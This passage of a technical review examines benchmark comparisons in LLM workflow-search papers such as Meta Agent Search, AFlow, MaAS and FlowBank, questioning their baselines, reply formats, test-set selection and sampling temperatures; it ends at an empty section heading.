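*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a firmer comparison for GSM8K. It tested the same release of GPT-3.5 Turbo with different reply formats, asking for step-by-step reasoning in every case and averaging over several wordings of the prompt. JSON is a text format that stores values in named fields, and JSON mode is a provider's setting that forces the model to produce valid JSON.

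| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, free text | 76.0% |
| Tam and colleagues, JSON with no fields specified | 74.7% |
| Tam and colleagues, JSON with specified fields | 49.3% |
| Tam and colleagues, JSON mode | 29.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, chain-of-thought | 34.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, CoT-SC, N = 5 | 37.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, best workflow found on MGSM | 69.5% |

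One free-text answer scored more than 6 points higher than the searched workflow. The comparison is not controlled, because the two groups used different prompts and different ways of extracting the answer. Still, the gap suggests that 34.9% is a poor measure of what chain-of-thought prompting can do with this model.

The JSON format is a plausible cause. In Hu and colleagues' framework, every call tells the executor model to reply exactly in JSON with specified fields, which for chain-of-thought are "thinking" and "answer". The printed version omits the body of the function that sends the request, so it doesn't show whether JSON mode was also on. The baseline of 34.9% falls between the scores that Tam and colleagues found for JSON mode and for specified fields. Their specified-fields scores had a standard deviation of 12 points across different wordings.

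Field order explains part of the loss of accuracy in JSON mode. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, and accuracy fell from 56.7% to 1.8%. They describe the same failure for reasoning tasks in general. Putting the answer first turns a chain-of-thought prompt into a request for a direct answer followed by an explanation, which the original chain-of-thought experiments found to be no better than answering directly. Only 0.13% of GPT-3.5's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, so unreadable replies were not the problem.

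Hu and colleagues built all the baselines in the same framework as the searched workflows, which they present as a guarantee of fairness. Every method therefore faced the same format instruction, but that instruction may not hurt every method equally. If a workflow's first call produces an analysis and its second call reads that analysis before answering, the reasoning comes before the answer regardless of the order of the fields in either reply. Such a workflow can gain many points by avoiding a problem that the format instruction causes and free text would not.

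Other results fit this explanation. SVAMP and ASDiv contain short word problems that often need only a step or two, so a direct answer is usually enough. Chain-of-thought scored 77.8% and 88.9% on them, and the best workflows from the MGSM search beat the best hand-built methods by only 4.1 and 2.6 points. OPRO, which rewrote the prompt, gained just 2.6 points on MGSM, and a better instruction would not help much if the reply still put the answer first. The baselines came closest to the listed scores on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Tam and colleagues found that JSON did little harm on classification tasks and sometimes helped, in one case raising GPT-3.5 from 44.1% to 55.5% on a medical diagnosis test.

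The explanation remains a hypothesis, because strict scoring could produce a similar shortfall. GPT-3.5 scored 43.7% on GSM8K when Tam and colleagues used a program that looked for a fixed phrase followed by a number, and 75.5% when they used a language model to extract the answers. The effect of JSON also varies greatly between models. With specified fields, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost nothing on GSM8K, while Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 86.5% to 23.4%, and 60% of its replies were unreadable.

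Rerunning the baselines in free text, with a short second call per question to copy the answer into JSON, would test the hypothesis directly. Tam and colleagues tried this two-step method and found that most models did about as well with it as in free text.

The gain on DROP is harder to dismiss. The searched workflow scored 9 points more than the figure listed for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 points more than OPRO. A step that trims the answer could account for some of this lead, because DROP gives partial credit for word overlap. The optimizer model's advice about how to read a passage could also account for some of it, but it is impossible to tell which without the winning program.

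Changing the executor model raised the score more than searching did. In its announcement of *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), OpenAI reported 87.0% on MGSM for the model, which cost over 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is 34 points above the workflow in the main results. Hu and colleagues recommend the newer model for future searches because it is cheaper and better.

### Winners chosen on the test set

Hu and colleagues ran every workflow on the ARC test set, not just the final winner. They plotted test accuracy for each round and used it to choose the three workflows for their transfer tests. Together, the 25 workflows made 7,500 attempts at test puzzles and 2,500 at validation puzzles.

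Jwalapuram and colleagues report that they wrote to the authors, who confirmed that the published results came from scoring every candidate on the test set and taking the highest score. They mention this when discussing ARC, and it is unclear whether the confirmation also covers the other benchmarks.

The size of this effect can be estimated as in the previous section. Suppose all 25 workflows had the same 8% accuracy as self-consistency. Over 300 puzzle attempts, randomness in the model's replies would give each score a standard error of at most √(0.08 × 0.92/300), or 1.6 points. The highest of 25 independent normal draws is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look about 3 points better than it is. The actual lead on ARC was 5.7 points, more than this randomness is likely to produce.

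The choice of puzzles also adds luck, since a different 60 might have suited another workflow. In the extreme case, each workflow either always solves a given puzzle or never does, and the standard error rises to √(0.08 × 0.92/60), or 3.5 points. The best of 25 scores would then be 6.9 points too high if the workflows' successes were independent. In practice, workflows tend to solve the same easy puzzles, and a correlation of 0.5 between them would reduce the excess to 4.9 points.

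Luck could therefore explain roughly 3 to 5 points of the 5.7-point lead if the workflows were all equally good, and less if some were really better than others. The baseline's 8.0% is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest score among five hand-built methods on the same puzzles. Testing both on new puzzles would show how much of the lead is due to luck. The validation set would have been a poor substitute for the test set in choosing a winner, because it has only 20 puzzles, each worth 5 points.

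If the winning workflows on the other benchmarks were also chosen by test score, selection bias would be too small to explain the large gains. On MGSM, the best of 30 equally good workflows would score at most about 3.6 points above its true accuracy, while the lead over the best hand-built method is 14.4 points. On MMLU, the bias would be at most about 3.3 points and the lead is 3.7. On GPQA-Diamond, the bias could be as large as the 3-point lead.

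### Transfer to other questions and models

Hu and colleagues also tested their workflows outside the setting in which the search found them. This is their best defence against the objection that the search picked them by luck, since a workflow that merely suited one set of questions should lose its advantage on another.

"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" also tests the top three MGSM workflows on other datasets without changing them. On GSM8K they scored between 64.5% and 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-built method. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, they scored between 27.6% and 31.2%, compared with 18.0%. These leads are far too large to be explained by luck in selecting the top three. However, MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, so both datasets are closely related to the one used for the search. The baselines are also weak on both, as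 they were on MGSM, so the transfer tests can't distinguish a good design from a fix for the reply format.

The results outside mathematics are mixed. On DROP, all three workflows scored between 70.4 and 71.9, above the best hand-built method (65.8) but well below the workflow designed for DROP (79.4) and close to the 70.2 listed for the model itself. On MMLU, only one of the three beat self-consistency, and the workflow that did best on MGSM scored 62.4%, 3 points below plain chain-of-thought. On GPQA-Diamond, all three scored slightly below self-consistency. Hu and colleagues describe the workflows as outperforming the baselines on MMLU and matching them on GPQA-Diamond, but the MMLU scores support at most a tie.

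For ARC, they kept the task and replaced the executor model. The next table lists the top three workflows in the same order throughout.

| Executor model | CoT-SC, N = 5 | Best hand-built method | Three searched workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.7%, 13.3%, 12.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.0%, 8.3%, 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 23.0% | 30.0%, 32.3%, 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.3% | 39.3% | 38.7%, 39.7%, 48.3% |

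With GPT-4o, all three workflows beat every hand-built method by at least 7 points. The runs with new models were independent of the runs used to select the workflows, so lucky replies during selection cannot explain these leads. However, the 60 test puzzles appear to have stayed the same, so some of the leads may reflect workflows that happened to suit those puzzles. The leads over self-consistency are larger, between 10 and 22 points with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are the strongest evidence in the paper that something in the workflows helps models other than GPT-3.5 and does more than work around GPT-3.5's trouble with JSON.

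Self-Refine, a much simpler method, provides part of that advantage. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 39.3%, level with two of the three searched workflows. It makes at most 11 calls, while the first workflow in the table makes up to 41.

The order of the three workflows also reversed. The one that ranked first with GPT-3.5 came last with each of the other models. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 needs an elaborate feedback mechanism because it judges answers poorly, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more revision. The GPT-3.5 ranking is weak evidence for this because the three scores were within one point of each other. The third workflow's lead with the stronger models is better supported, since it beat Self-Refine by 14 points with GPT-4o and 9 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

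None of the transfer tests adjusted the budgets. Self-consistency still had five samples, while the workflows it was compared with could make several times as many calls and check their programs against the worked examples. Majority voting may be the wrong baseline for ARC anyway. An alternative that the tests did not include is repeated sampling with the same check, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and as many calls as the third workflow makes.

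## Tree search over workflows: the evidence from AFlow

Meta Agent Search gives its optimizer model the whole archive of earlier workflows in every round, but only an overall score for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that the growing amount of code makes it hard for the model to identify what to improve. AFlow instead gives the optimizer model one earlier workflow, a record of past attempts to change it, and examples of that workflow's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor model, the resulting workflows beat self-consistency on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 9.8 points. The two largest leads are on benchmarks where the workflow could run code and self-consistency could not.

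### How the search works

AFlow is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a complete workflow rather than a game position, and each branch is one edit to the workflow rather than a move. The root is a blank template with a single model call.

The edits can use operators from a list that didi (2024) sets by hand for each benchmark, in the released script that starts a search. Searches on mathematics get Programmer, which writes and runs Python code. Searches on coding get Test, which runs a program on test cases and prompts the executor model for repairs. Every search gets ScEnsemble, which prompts the executor model to pick the most consistent of several candidates, and Custom, a model call whose prompt the optimizer model writes. So a person had already decided before the search that code might help with mathematics,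 although AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K without the ready-made operators.

The search proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the questions for validation and 80% for testing. Run the blank template five times on the validation questions and keep those whose scores vary most between runs.
2. Choose a workflow to edit from the three best so far and the blank template.
3. Give the optimizer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chosen workflow, the earlier edits to it with their effects, and logs that pair its answers with the expected ones. The model makes one change to the code or prompts.
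4. Run the new workflow five times on the validation questions and average the scores.
5. Record the edit under the workflow it came from, along with whether the score rose or fell. Return to step 2, and stop after 20 rounds or when the top three have not changed for five rounds.

Step 2 picks workflow i with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))},$$

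where n is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the workflow's score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the other favours high scores. The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, while the appendix swaps the two values.

The strength of this preference depends on the scale of the scores, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. Suppose the candidates are three workflows from their MATH search, with scores of 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, and the blank template, with 48.7%. If the formula uses percentages, the probabilities are 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. If it uses fractions such as 0.551, as the printed search log does, all four probabilities are within half a percentage point of 25%, so the search hardly prefers good workflows.

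AFlow chooses its winning workflow by validation score, unlike the ARC experiment with Meta Agent Search. On MATH, luck seems to have played little part in that choice. The winning workflow beat the blank template by 6.4 points on the validation questions and a direct call by 7.6 points on the test questions.

### A lead of 4.3 points, mostly from two benchmarks

The table gives test scores with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over three runs. HotpotQA and DROP use F1, and the other benchmarks use the percentage of problems solved. Before the split, the MATH set had 617 problems of the highest difficulty, from four topics. Zhang and colleagues also ran Meta Agent Search, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its optimizer model.

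| Benchmark | Direct call | CoT | CoT-SC, N = 5 | Meta Agent Search | AFlow | AFlow's lead over CoT-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 | 5.8 |
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 88.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 3.1 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 0.8 |
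| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 4.3 |

In its abstract, AFlow reports an average improvement of 5.7% over the best earlier methods. This is a relative improvement, from 76.0 to 80.3, or 4.3 points. The reported 19.5% improvement over Meta Agent Search is also relative, and equals 13.1 points.

Self-consistency is the strongest hand-built method on average, and no other hand-built method beats it by more than 0.4 points on any benchmark. MBPP accounts for 38% of AFlow's total lead over self-consistency, and MBPP and MATH together account for 60%. Without MBPP, AFlow's average lead is 3.2 points.

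Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error. The HumanEval test set contains 131 of the benchmark's 164 problems, so the 3.1-point lead there is four problems. On MATH the lead is about 29 problems out of roughly 494. The 0.8-point lead on GSM8K is too small to show much without a margin of error, and all the methods except Meta Agent Search and two of the hand-built ones scored above 92% there.

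### The workflow for competition mathematics

The best workflow for MATH is short enough to follow in full:

1. Programmer writes a Python program for the problem and runs it. If the program fails, it tries again, up to three times in total.
2. A model call reads the problem and the program's output and writes a worked solution.
3. Another call writes a detailed solution without seeing that output.
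4. Two further calls, both with the same prompt, solve the problem step by step.
5. A final call picks one of the four solutions.

The workflow takes six to eight calls, not many more than the five or six of self-consistency. It may use more tokens, because its prompts call for long explanations and, in one case, a comment on the significance of the result. Still, going from one chain of thought to five votes added only 1.6 points on MATH, so one or two more votes would be unlikely to add another 5.8.

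Running code is a more likely cause. In the search log, adding Programmer to the blank template, together with a call to refine its output, raised the validation score from 48.7% to 52.4%, the largest gain from a single edit. Generating several solutions and picking one then added 0.3 points, and the detailed solution added 2.4. But the Programmer edit also added an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, so some of its 3.7 points may come from the answer format. Zhang and colleagues note that the search could infer such formatting rules from the logs without access to the scoring code.

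AFlow also describes a failed edit that added selection among several solutions to the blank template, without Programmer, and lowered the score to 43.4%. It attributes the drop partly to removing Programmer and partly to the lack of a strict answer format, but the blank template already lacked both. The new prompt also asked for a concise final answer, which may have shortened the reasoning.

Other entries in the log suggest that prompt wording and chance matter as much as the arrangement of the calls. The optimizer model proposed adding ScEnsemble to the round 2 workflow three times, in nearly identical words, and the results scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. It later proposed essentially the same edit to the round 3 workflow three times, and the results scored 55.1%, which became the winner, 53.8% and 50.4%. Each spread of about 5 points is larger than the gain from adding Programmer. A chain-of-thought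 prompt might also have improved if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rewritten it several times and kept the best version.

### The workflow for short Python problems

The best MBPP workflow adds one step to the coding example shown earlier. If the program still fails after three repairs, a last call tries to fix it, and the workflow returns that version without running it. The workflow uses four to eight calls in total, again close to the baseline.

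The important difference is that the workflow, unlike self-consistency, can check its program against the first of the benchmark's own test cases for each problem and repair it before submitting.

Even one test can resolve an ambiguity in a short problem statement. If a problem asks for the elements that two tuples share, a correct program could return a tuple, a list or a set, and only one of these might pass. Voting among five programs doesn't help if they all return a list, but a single failed test shows the required type.

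Another MBPP workflow from the same search has an extra call that writes three to five new tests. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a hand-built workflow in which the model writes tests and a program runs them. But the printed code only adds the new tests to the problem description, which the model sees when it repairs a program. It never runs the tests, because the function that executes the program receives only the program and its name. The only feedback from running code still comes from the benchmark's test case.

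### Fairer baselines

Sampling explains even less of the gain on HotpotQA. The best workflow there makes three attempts at the answer, compared with five for self-consistency, yet scores 4.6 points higher. The gain most likely comes from its final call, which shortens the answer to suit the F1 score.

The missing baseline therefore differs by type of task.

| Benchmarks | AFlow's lead over CoT-SC | What the search could use | Fairer baseline |
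|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, HumanEval | 9.8, 3.1 | Running programs on tests, then repairing them | Sample programs and return the first that passes the same tests |
| MATH, GSM8K | 5.8, 0.8 | Running Python code | Write and run a program for every sample, then vote on the outputs |
| HotpotQA, DROP | 4.6, 1.8 | Logs of expected answers, which reveal the preferred format | Add a format instruction to the chain-of-thought prompt, then vote on the short answers |

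Each baseline should also be tuned, with a sampling temperature above zero and up to 20 attempts at writing its prompt. For the coding benchmarks, a version of the sample-and-test loop that also repairs code would be useful. If AFlow beat the loop without repairs but tied with the loop that has them, its advantage would come from repair, a simple method that can be found without tree search.

The HumanEval results suggest that the sampling loop would be cheap. With one direct call per problem, DeepSeek-V2.5 solved 88.6% of the problems for a total of $0.0127. When it ran the workflow that AFlow had found with GPT-4o-mini, it solved 93.9% for $0.0291. For about $0.027, slightly less than the workflow cost, a loop could try every problem once and retry each of the 11.4% that a direct call gets wrong up to ten times, which is at most 1 + 0.114 × 10 = 2.14 calls per problem on average. A visible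 test would miss some of the wrong programs, so the loop would retry less often, making it cheaper but less accurate.

### Self-consistency at temperature zero

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2.5 at temperature 1 and all other executor models at 0. If GPT-4o-mini also ran at 0 for self-consistency, the answers it voted over in the main table varied little. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that low temperatures risk amplifying a model's biases, while high temperatures require many samples before the vote becomes stable.

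A temperature of 0 would hurt the workflows less than self-consistency. The MATH workflow gets variety from its prompts. One solution starts from code output, one follows a detailed prompt, and two follow a shorter prompt, so only the last two would be nearly identical. The MBPP workflow samples three programs from one prompt, so its selection step would be almost useless at temperature 0. It would still have the test and the repairs, which makes them an even more likely source of its lead.

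The released code does not show whether the baseline used a different temperature. XiangJinYu, a Hugging Face user whose name resembles that of AFlow's second author, Jinyu Xiang, published a copy whose example configuration sets the temperature to 0 for both models. The AFlow folder in the copy has subfolders for benchmarks, data and scripts, but none for baselines. In the accompanying instructions, Zhang and colleagues offer the workflows and prompts from each round and the winners' test data, but do not mention baseline code. These files contain no temperature override for self-consistency, but the baseline may have run from code they do not include.

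The scores do not establish whether self-consistency ran at temperature 0. It beat a single chain of thought by 1.3 points on average, which would be impossible if its five answers were always identical. An undocumented temperature setting could explain the gain, but so could the small differences between runs that occur even at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues print a workflow from their run of Meta Agent Search that sets its own temperatures of 0.3 to 0.7, so apparently not every model call used temperature 0.

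The HumanEval results are a reason not to attribute the whole gap between self-consistency and AFlow to temperature. Voting over five answers solved four more problems than a single chain of thought with GPT-4o-mini, and two more with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With DeepSeek-V2.5, the only model with a documented temperature above zero, voting solved one problem fewer. These differences are too small to show that more varied answers don't help, but they don't suggest that a higher temperature would have closed the gap. Rerunning self-consistency at a temperature of 0.7 would test this directly and inexpensively.

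### Meta Agent Search in a competitor's hands

In this comparison, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, which is 5.6 points below a single direct call to the same model. It trailed the direct call on five of the six benchmarks, including by 18.4 points on MBPP and 13.2 on MATH. It beat the direct call only on DROP, where it still scored below chain-of-thought.

Zhang and colleagues blame the search algorithm, which they say explores widely without converging on good workflows. An inefficient search can waste its 30 rounds, but it should not score far below the baselines in the table. Hu and colleagues designed the archive to start with hand-built methods, including chain-of-thought and self-consistency, so a search that found nothing new could return one of these. The search scored 53.4 on MBPP, where chain-of-thought scored 71.8, which suggests that something else went wrong.

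The reply format may be responsible for these losses. The printed workflow from the Meta Agent Search run uses the same kind of model call as Hu and colleagues' framework, with named fields for the thinking and the answer. That framework has the model reply in JSON, which seems to have hurt GPT-3.5 badly in their experiments. Programs and LaTeX formulas are awkward to write in JSON because quotation marks, line breaks and backslashes must be escaped. AFlow lets each call use free text, Markdown, XML or JSON, and a comment in its code recommends Markdown for programs. If the starting methods in the archive had the same trouble with JSON, even the best of them would have scored badly. This would fit the results, since the losses were largest on a coding benchmark and on competition mathematics, but nobody has published the starting methods' scores from this run.

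The workflow it found for HotpotQA makes 14 model calls. The model first answers the question as three different experts. There are then two rounds of "retrieval", verification and revision, and a final call combines everything. In the retrieval step, the model is only told to consult a knowledge base and has no search engine or database to use. The final prompt has no instruction to keep the answer short, although the F1 score rewards short answers. This workflow scored 3.6 points lower than a direct call.

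AFlow's 13.1-point lead over Meta Agent Search is therefore weak evidence that tree search is the better algorithm. The two systems also differed in reply format, available operators and feedback, not only in how they chose the next workflow. Researchers also know their own system better than a competitor's and have more reason to fix it when it scores badly. If a competing system scores below a single direct model call, it probably needs debugging before a comparison with it is informative.

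### Other executor models and cheaper models

AFlow's best results come from workflows found with one model and run with another. Zhang and colleagues searched on HumanEval twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the executor model and once with DeepSeek-V2.5, then ran the best workflow from each search with four models.

| Executor model | Direct call | CoT-SC, N = 5 | Best hand-built method | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
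|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

The workflow found with GPT-4o-mini beat every hand-built method with all four models, which suggests that it does more than work around a weakness of one model. But its lead with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only two problems out of 131, and all four models ran the workflows on the same test problems. The workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored below self-consistency when GPT-4o-mini ran it, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that different models need different workflows.

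The workflows also keep their tool advantage in these transfer experiments. Test feedback should help any model that sometimes writes a wrong program and can repair it, so we would expect good transfer if that feedback caused most of the gain.

AFlow's results are more impressive on cost. DeepSeek-V2.5 with the workflow found by GPT-4o-mini scored 93.9%, the same as a direct call to GPT-4o, for less than 5% of the cost. GPT-4o-mini with its own workflow scored 94.7% for $0.0513. Self-consistency with GPT-4o reached the same score for a reported $5.03, about 98 times as much. Anyone solving many such problems who can run tests would do better with the cheap model and the workflow than with either GPT-4o baseline. Much of the saving comes from the prices of the models, though. A direct call to DeepSeek-V2.5 already costs 2% as much as one to GPT-4o, and adding the workflow gives up a little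 of that saving to gain 5.3 points.

The reported costs of the hand-built methods also look like estimates. Relative to chain-of-thought, self-consistency costs about 6.48 times as much, debate 8.23 times and Self-Refine 4.45 times, and these ratios are the same for all four models, apart from rounding. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, since models write answers of different lengths and Self-Refine can stop after different numbers of revisions. Zhang and colleagues may have measured the ratios once and applied them to every model. The relative costs of AFlow's workflows do vary, with the GPT-4o-mini workflow costing between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much as chain-of-thought. Estimated costs would not reverse the comparison, because five sampled programs must cost more than two, but they make the factor of 98 only approximate.

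Zhang and colleagues also tried AFlow on tasks with no correct answer, using GPT-4o as a judge during the search and three paid annotators to check its ratings. One task was to write a 20,000-word novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to do this in a single reply and offered planning advice instead. After eight rounds, AFlow's workflow wrote an outline, then character profiles, then the chapters one by one. It produced 27,000 words, and the annotators' average rating rose from 2 to 19.3 out of 20, while the cost rose from half a cent to 86 cents. The search and the evaluation used the same single request, so the result is weak evidence about other novels. But several calls can do something here that voting cannot, because voting over short refusals does not produce a book. The natural baseline would be a loop that asks for an outline and then for one chapter at a time.

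## What later workflow-search papers compare themselves with

AFlow searches for one workflow and uses it to answer every question in a benchmark. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 choose or write a workflow for each question instead, but most papers still compare with self-consistency over three or five answers, using an untuned prompt. The baseline's score also varies widely between papers. With GPT-4o-mini on almost the same set of competition problems, published scores for self-consistency over five answers range from 47.9% to 57.8%, a wider gap than many of the searches' reported leads.

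### From one workflow per dataset to one per question

Some newer systems keep AFlow's goal of a single workflow but change how they search for it. *A2Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps AFlow's tree search but drops its hand-written operators. Instead, a language model reads solved examples, writes a small piece of code for each step, groups similar pieces and merges them into general operators. Zhao, Wei and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier methods of 2.4% on general benchmarks and 19.3% on embodied tasks, where a model acts in a simulated environment. Since the operators come from solved examples, a fair baseline would put the same examples into a chain-of-thought prompt. DebFlow (2025) uses debate and reflection to improve workflows but relies on AFlow's operators, as Zhao, Wei and colleagues note.

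*BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a workflow one step at a time. The optimizer model extends several partial workflows, completes each in several ways and scores the completed versions on validation questions. The search then copies partial workflows at random, with probability proportional to the average of $e^R$ over their completed versions, where R is validation accuracy between 0 and 1. This favors better workflows only mildly, since one with 70% accuracy gets $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ times the weight of one with 60%. A separate step edits one of the three best workflows, and the search returns the workflow with the highest validation score from any round. The method therefore still relies heavily on picking the best of many candidates.

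MaAS was an early move to one workflow per question. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, start from a list of operators that includes a direct call, chain-of-thought, self-consistency, refinement and ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A small network reads the question and chooses operators for up to four layers, or stops early if the question looks easy. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, training handles one question at a time: sample workflows, run them, and shift the network towards the ones that did well. Workflow k gets the weight

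$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i},$$

where $p_k$ measures how well it answered and $C_k$ is its token cost. Suppose four sampled workflows cost 1, 1, 2 and 4 units and two of them answer correctly. Each correct one gets 0.5 from the first term, while the largest λ in the paper, 0.01, subtracts at most 0.005. Cost therefore mainly separates workflows that answer equally well. After each question, a language model also rewrites the operators' prompts, temperatures and internal structure.

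That rewriting seems to matter more than the choice of operators. Without it, MaAS falls from 51.8% to 48.2% on MATH, only 0.3 points above self-consistency, a difference of fewer than two problems. On HumanEval, it still leads by 1.6 points. The rewriting can change more than wording, but the results suggest that a baseline with a rewritten prompt would score much closer to MaAS.

ScoreFlow, also from 2025, trains a language model to write a new workflow for each question. As Yuan, Zhou and colleagues describe it, the model writes several workflows for a training question, and ScoreFlow scores them and pairs better ones with worse ones. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write workflows like the better ones.

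*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs its whole search while answering a question. The model splits the question into a graph of subtasks, writes a small program for each, and tries variations when the first attempt looks uncertain. If a subtask keeps failing, the model redraws the graph. This needs no training data, but the search can't use the correct answer as a guide, so a language model grades the candidates after a check that their code runs. On MATH, the grader's decisions to accept or reject matched whether the final answer was correct 85.8% of the time.

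*FlowBank* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compromises between searching once and searching for every question. It runs an AFlow-like search for 30 rounds, keeps a handful of workflows that solve different questions, and trains a small network to choose among them. During most of the search, a training question that no workflow solves has weight 1, and one that four workflows solve has weight 1/5, so the search concentrates on questions that few workflows solve. On MATH, the chosen workflows score 69.3%, whereas a perfect chooser would reach 83.7%. Part of that potential may not require elaborate workflows, since differently worded chain-of-thought prompts would also solve different questions.

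### The comparisons in outline

The table gives the lead over self-consistency in points, counting every benchmark equally. ScoreFlow's row comes from the rerun by Yuan, Deng and colleagues.

| System | What the search produces | Executor model | N | Baseline prompt | Same tools | Equal inference budget | Search cost reported | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaAS | A choice of operators for each question | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | No tuning described | No | No | Tokens, dollars and time | 4.7 |
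| ScoreFlow | A new workflow for each question | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Standard, untuned | Not stated | No, but costs listed | No | 7.5 |
| BayesFlow | One workflow per dataset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | From Meta Agent Search's code | Yes | No | Tokens, for other model pairs | 30.3 |
| BayesFlow | One workflow per dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | From Meta Agent Search's code | Yes | No | Tokens, on two benchmarks | 26.5 |
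| FlowBank | A small set of workflows and a chooser | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Standard, untuned | No | Close on average | No | 11.5 |
| HierFlow | A search for each question | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Settings from the original paper | No | No | Included in the cost per question | 5.0 |

FlowBank and HierFlow use temperature 0 by default, which should make the five votes nearly identical. But the low temperature may not be the main reason voting helps so little. Zhang, Niu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, and five votes still beat a single chain of thought by only 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 in FlowBank's experiments.

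### Different scores for the same baseline

AFlow, MaAS, HierFlow and FlowBank all report results for GPT-4o-mini with a direct call and with a vote over five answers. Their MATH sets are nearly the same, with 605 or 617 problems before the split.

| Benchmark | Method | AFlow paper | MaAS paper | HierFlow paper | FlowBank paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Direct call | 48.6 | 46.29 | 47.33 | 56.58 |
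| MATH | CoT-SC, N = 5 | 50.4 | 47.91 | 49.18 | 57.82 |
| MATH | The paper's own system | 56.2 | 51.82 | 53.70 | 69.34 |
| GSM8K | Direct call | 92.7 | 87.45 | 87.39 | not run |
| GSM8K | CoT-SC, N = 5 | 92.7 | 87.57 | 87.87 | not run |
| GSM8K | The paper's own system | 93.5 | 92.30 | 92.70 | not run |
| MBPP | Direct call | 71.8 | 71.83 | 71.85 | 72.92 |
| MBPP | CoT-SC, N = 5 | 73.6 | 73.60 | 73.61 | 73.98 |
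| MBPP | The paper's own system | 83.4 | 82.17 | 82.40 | 84.26 |

On MATH, a single direct call in FlowBank's experiments scored higher than the finished systems in the other three papers. The test problems may differ a little, but 8 to 10 points is a large gap for one model answering directly. Likely causes are the prompt wording and how a program extracts and checks the answer, and a workflow search can adjust both.

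On GSM8K, MaAS and HierFlow outperform self-consistency by 4.7 and 4.8 points. But in AFlow's experiments, the same model scored 92.7% with a direct call, which is above MaAS and level with HierFlow. If that score holds under the later papers' test conditions, neither method outperforms a direct call on this benchmark.

The MBPP baselines, by contrast, are oddly similar across three papers. Their scores for a direct call and for self-consistency with five samples match to within 0.05 points, although AFlow used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 and Zhang, Niu and colleagues used it at 1. The MaAS and HierFlow tables share seven methods, and six of them agree to within 0.1 points on MBPP, or a third of a problem. They agree this closely even though Meta Agent Search, one of the six, would normally find a different workflow each time, and HierFlow's own runs of the seven methods have standard deviations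 of 0.7 to 1.2 points.

This agreement is easier to explain if the scores were reused from published papers than if they came from new runs. However, Li, Liu and colleagues write that they implemented every baseline with the best settings from its original paper, and their MATH scores differ from the MaAS paper's by up to 1.8 points. They also say the results are averages of three runs, but all 24 scores on HumanEval and MATH correspond to whole numbers of solved problems. Averages of three runs usually would not, so these scores may come from single runs.

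### A vote that lowers accuracy by 53 points

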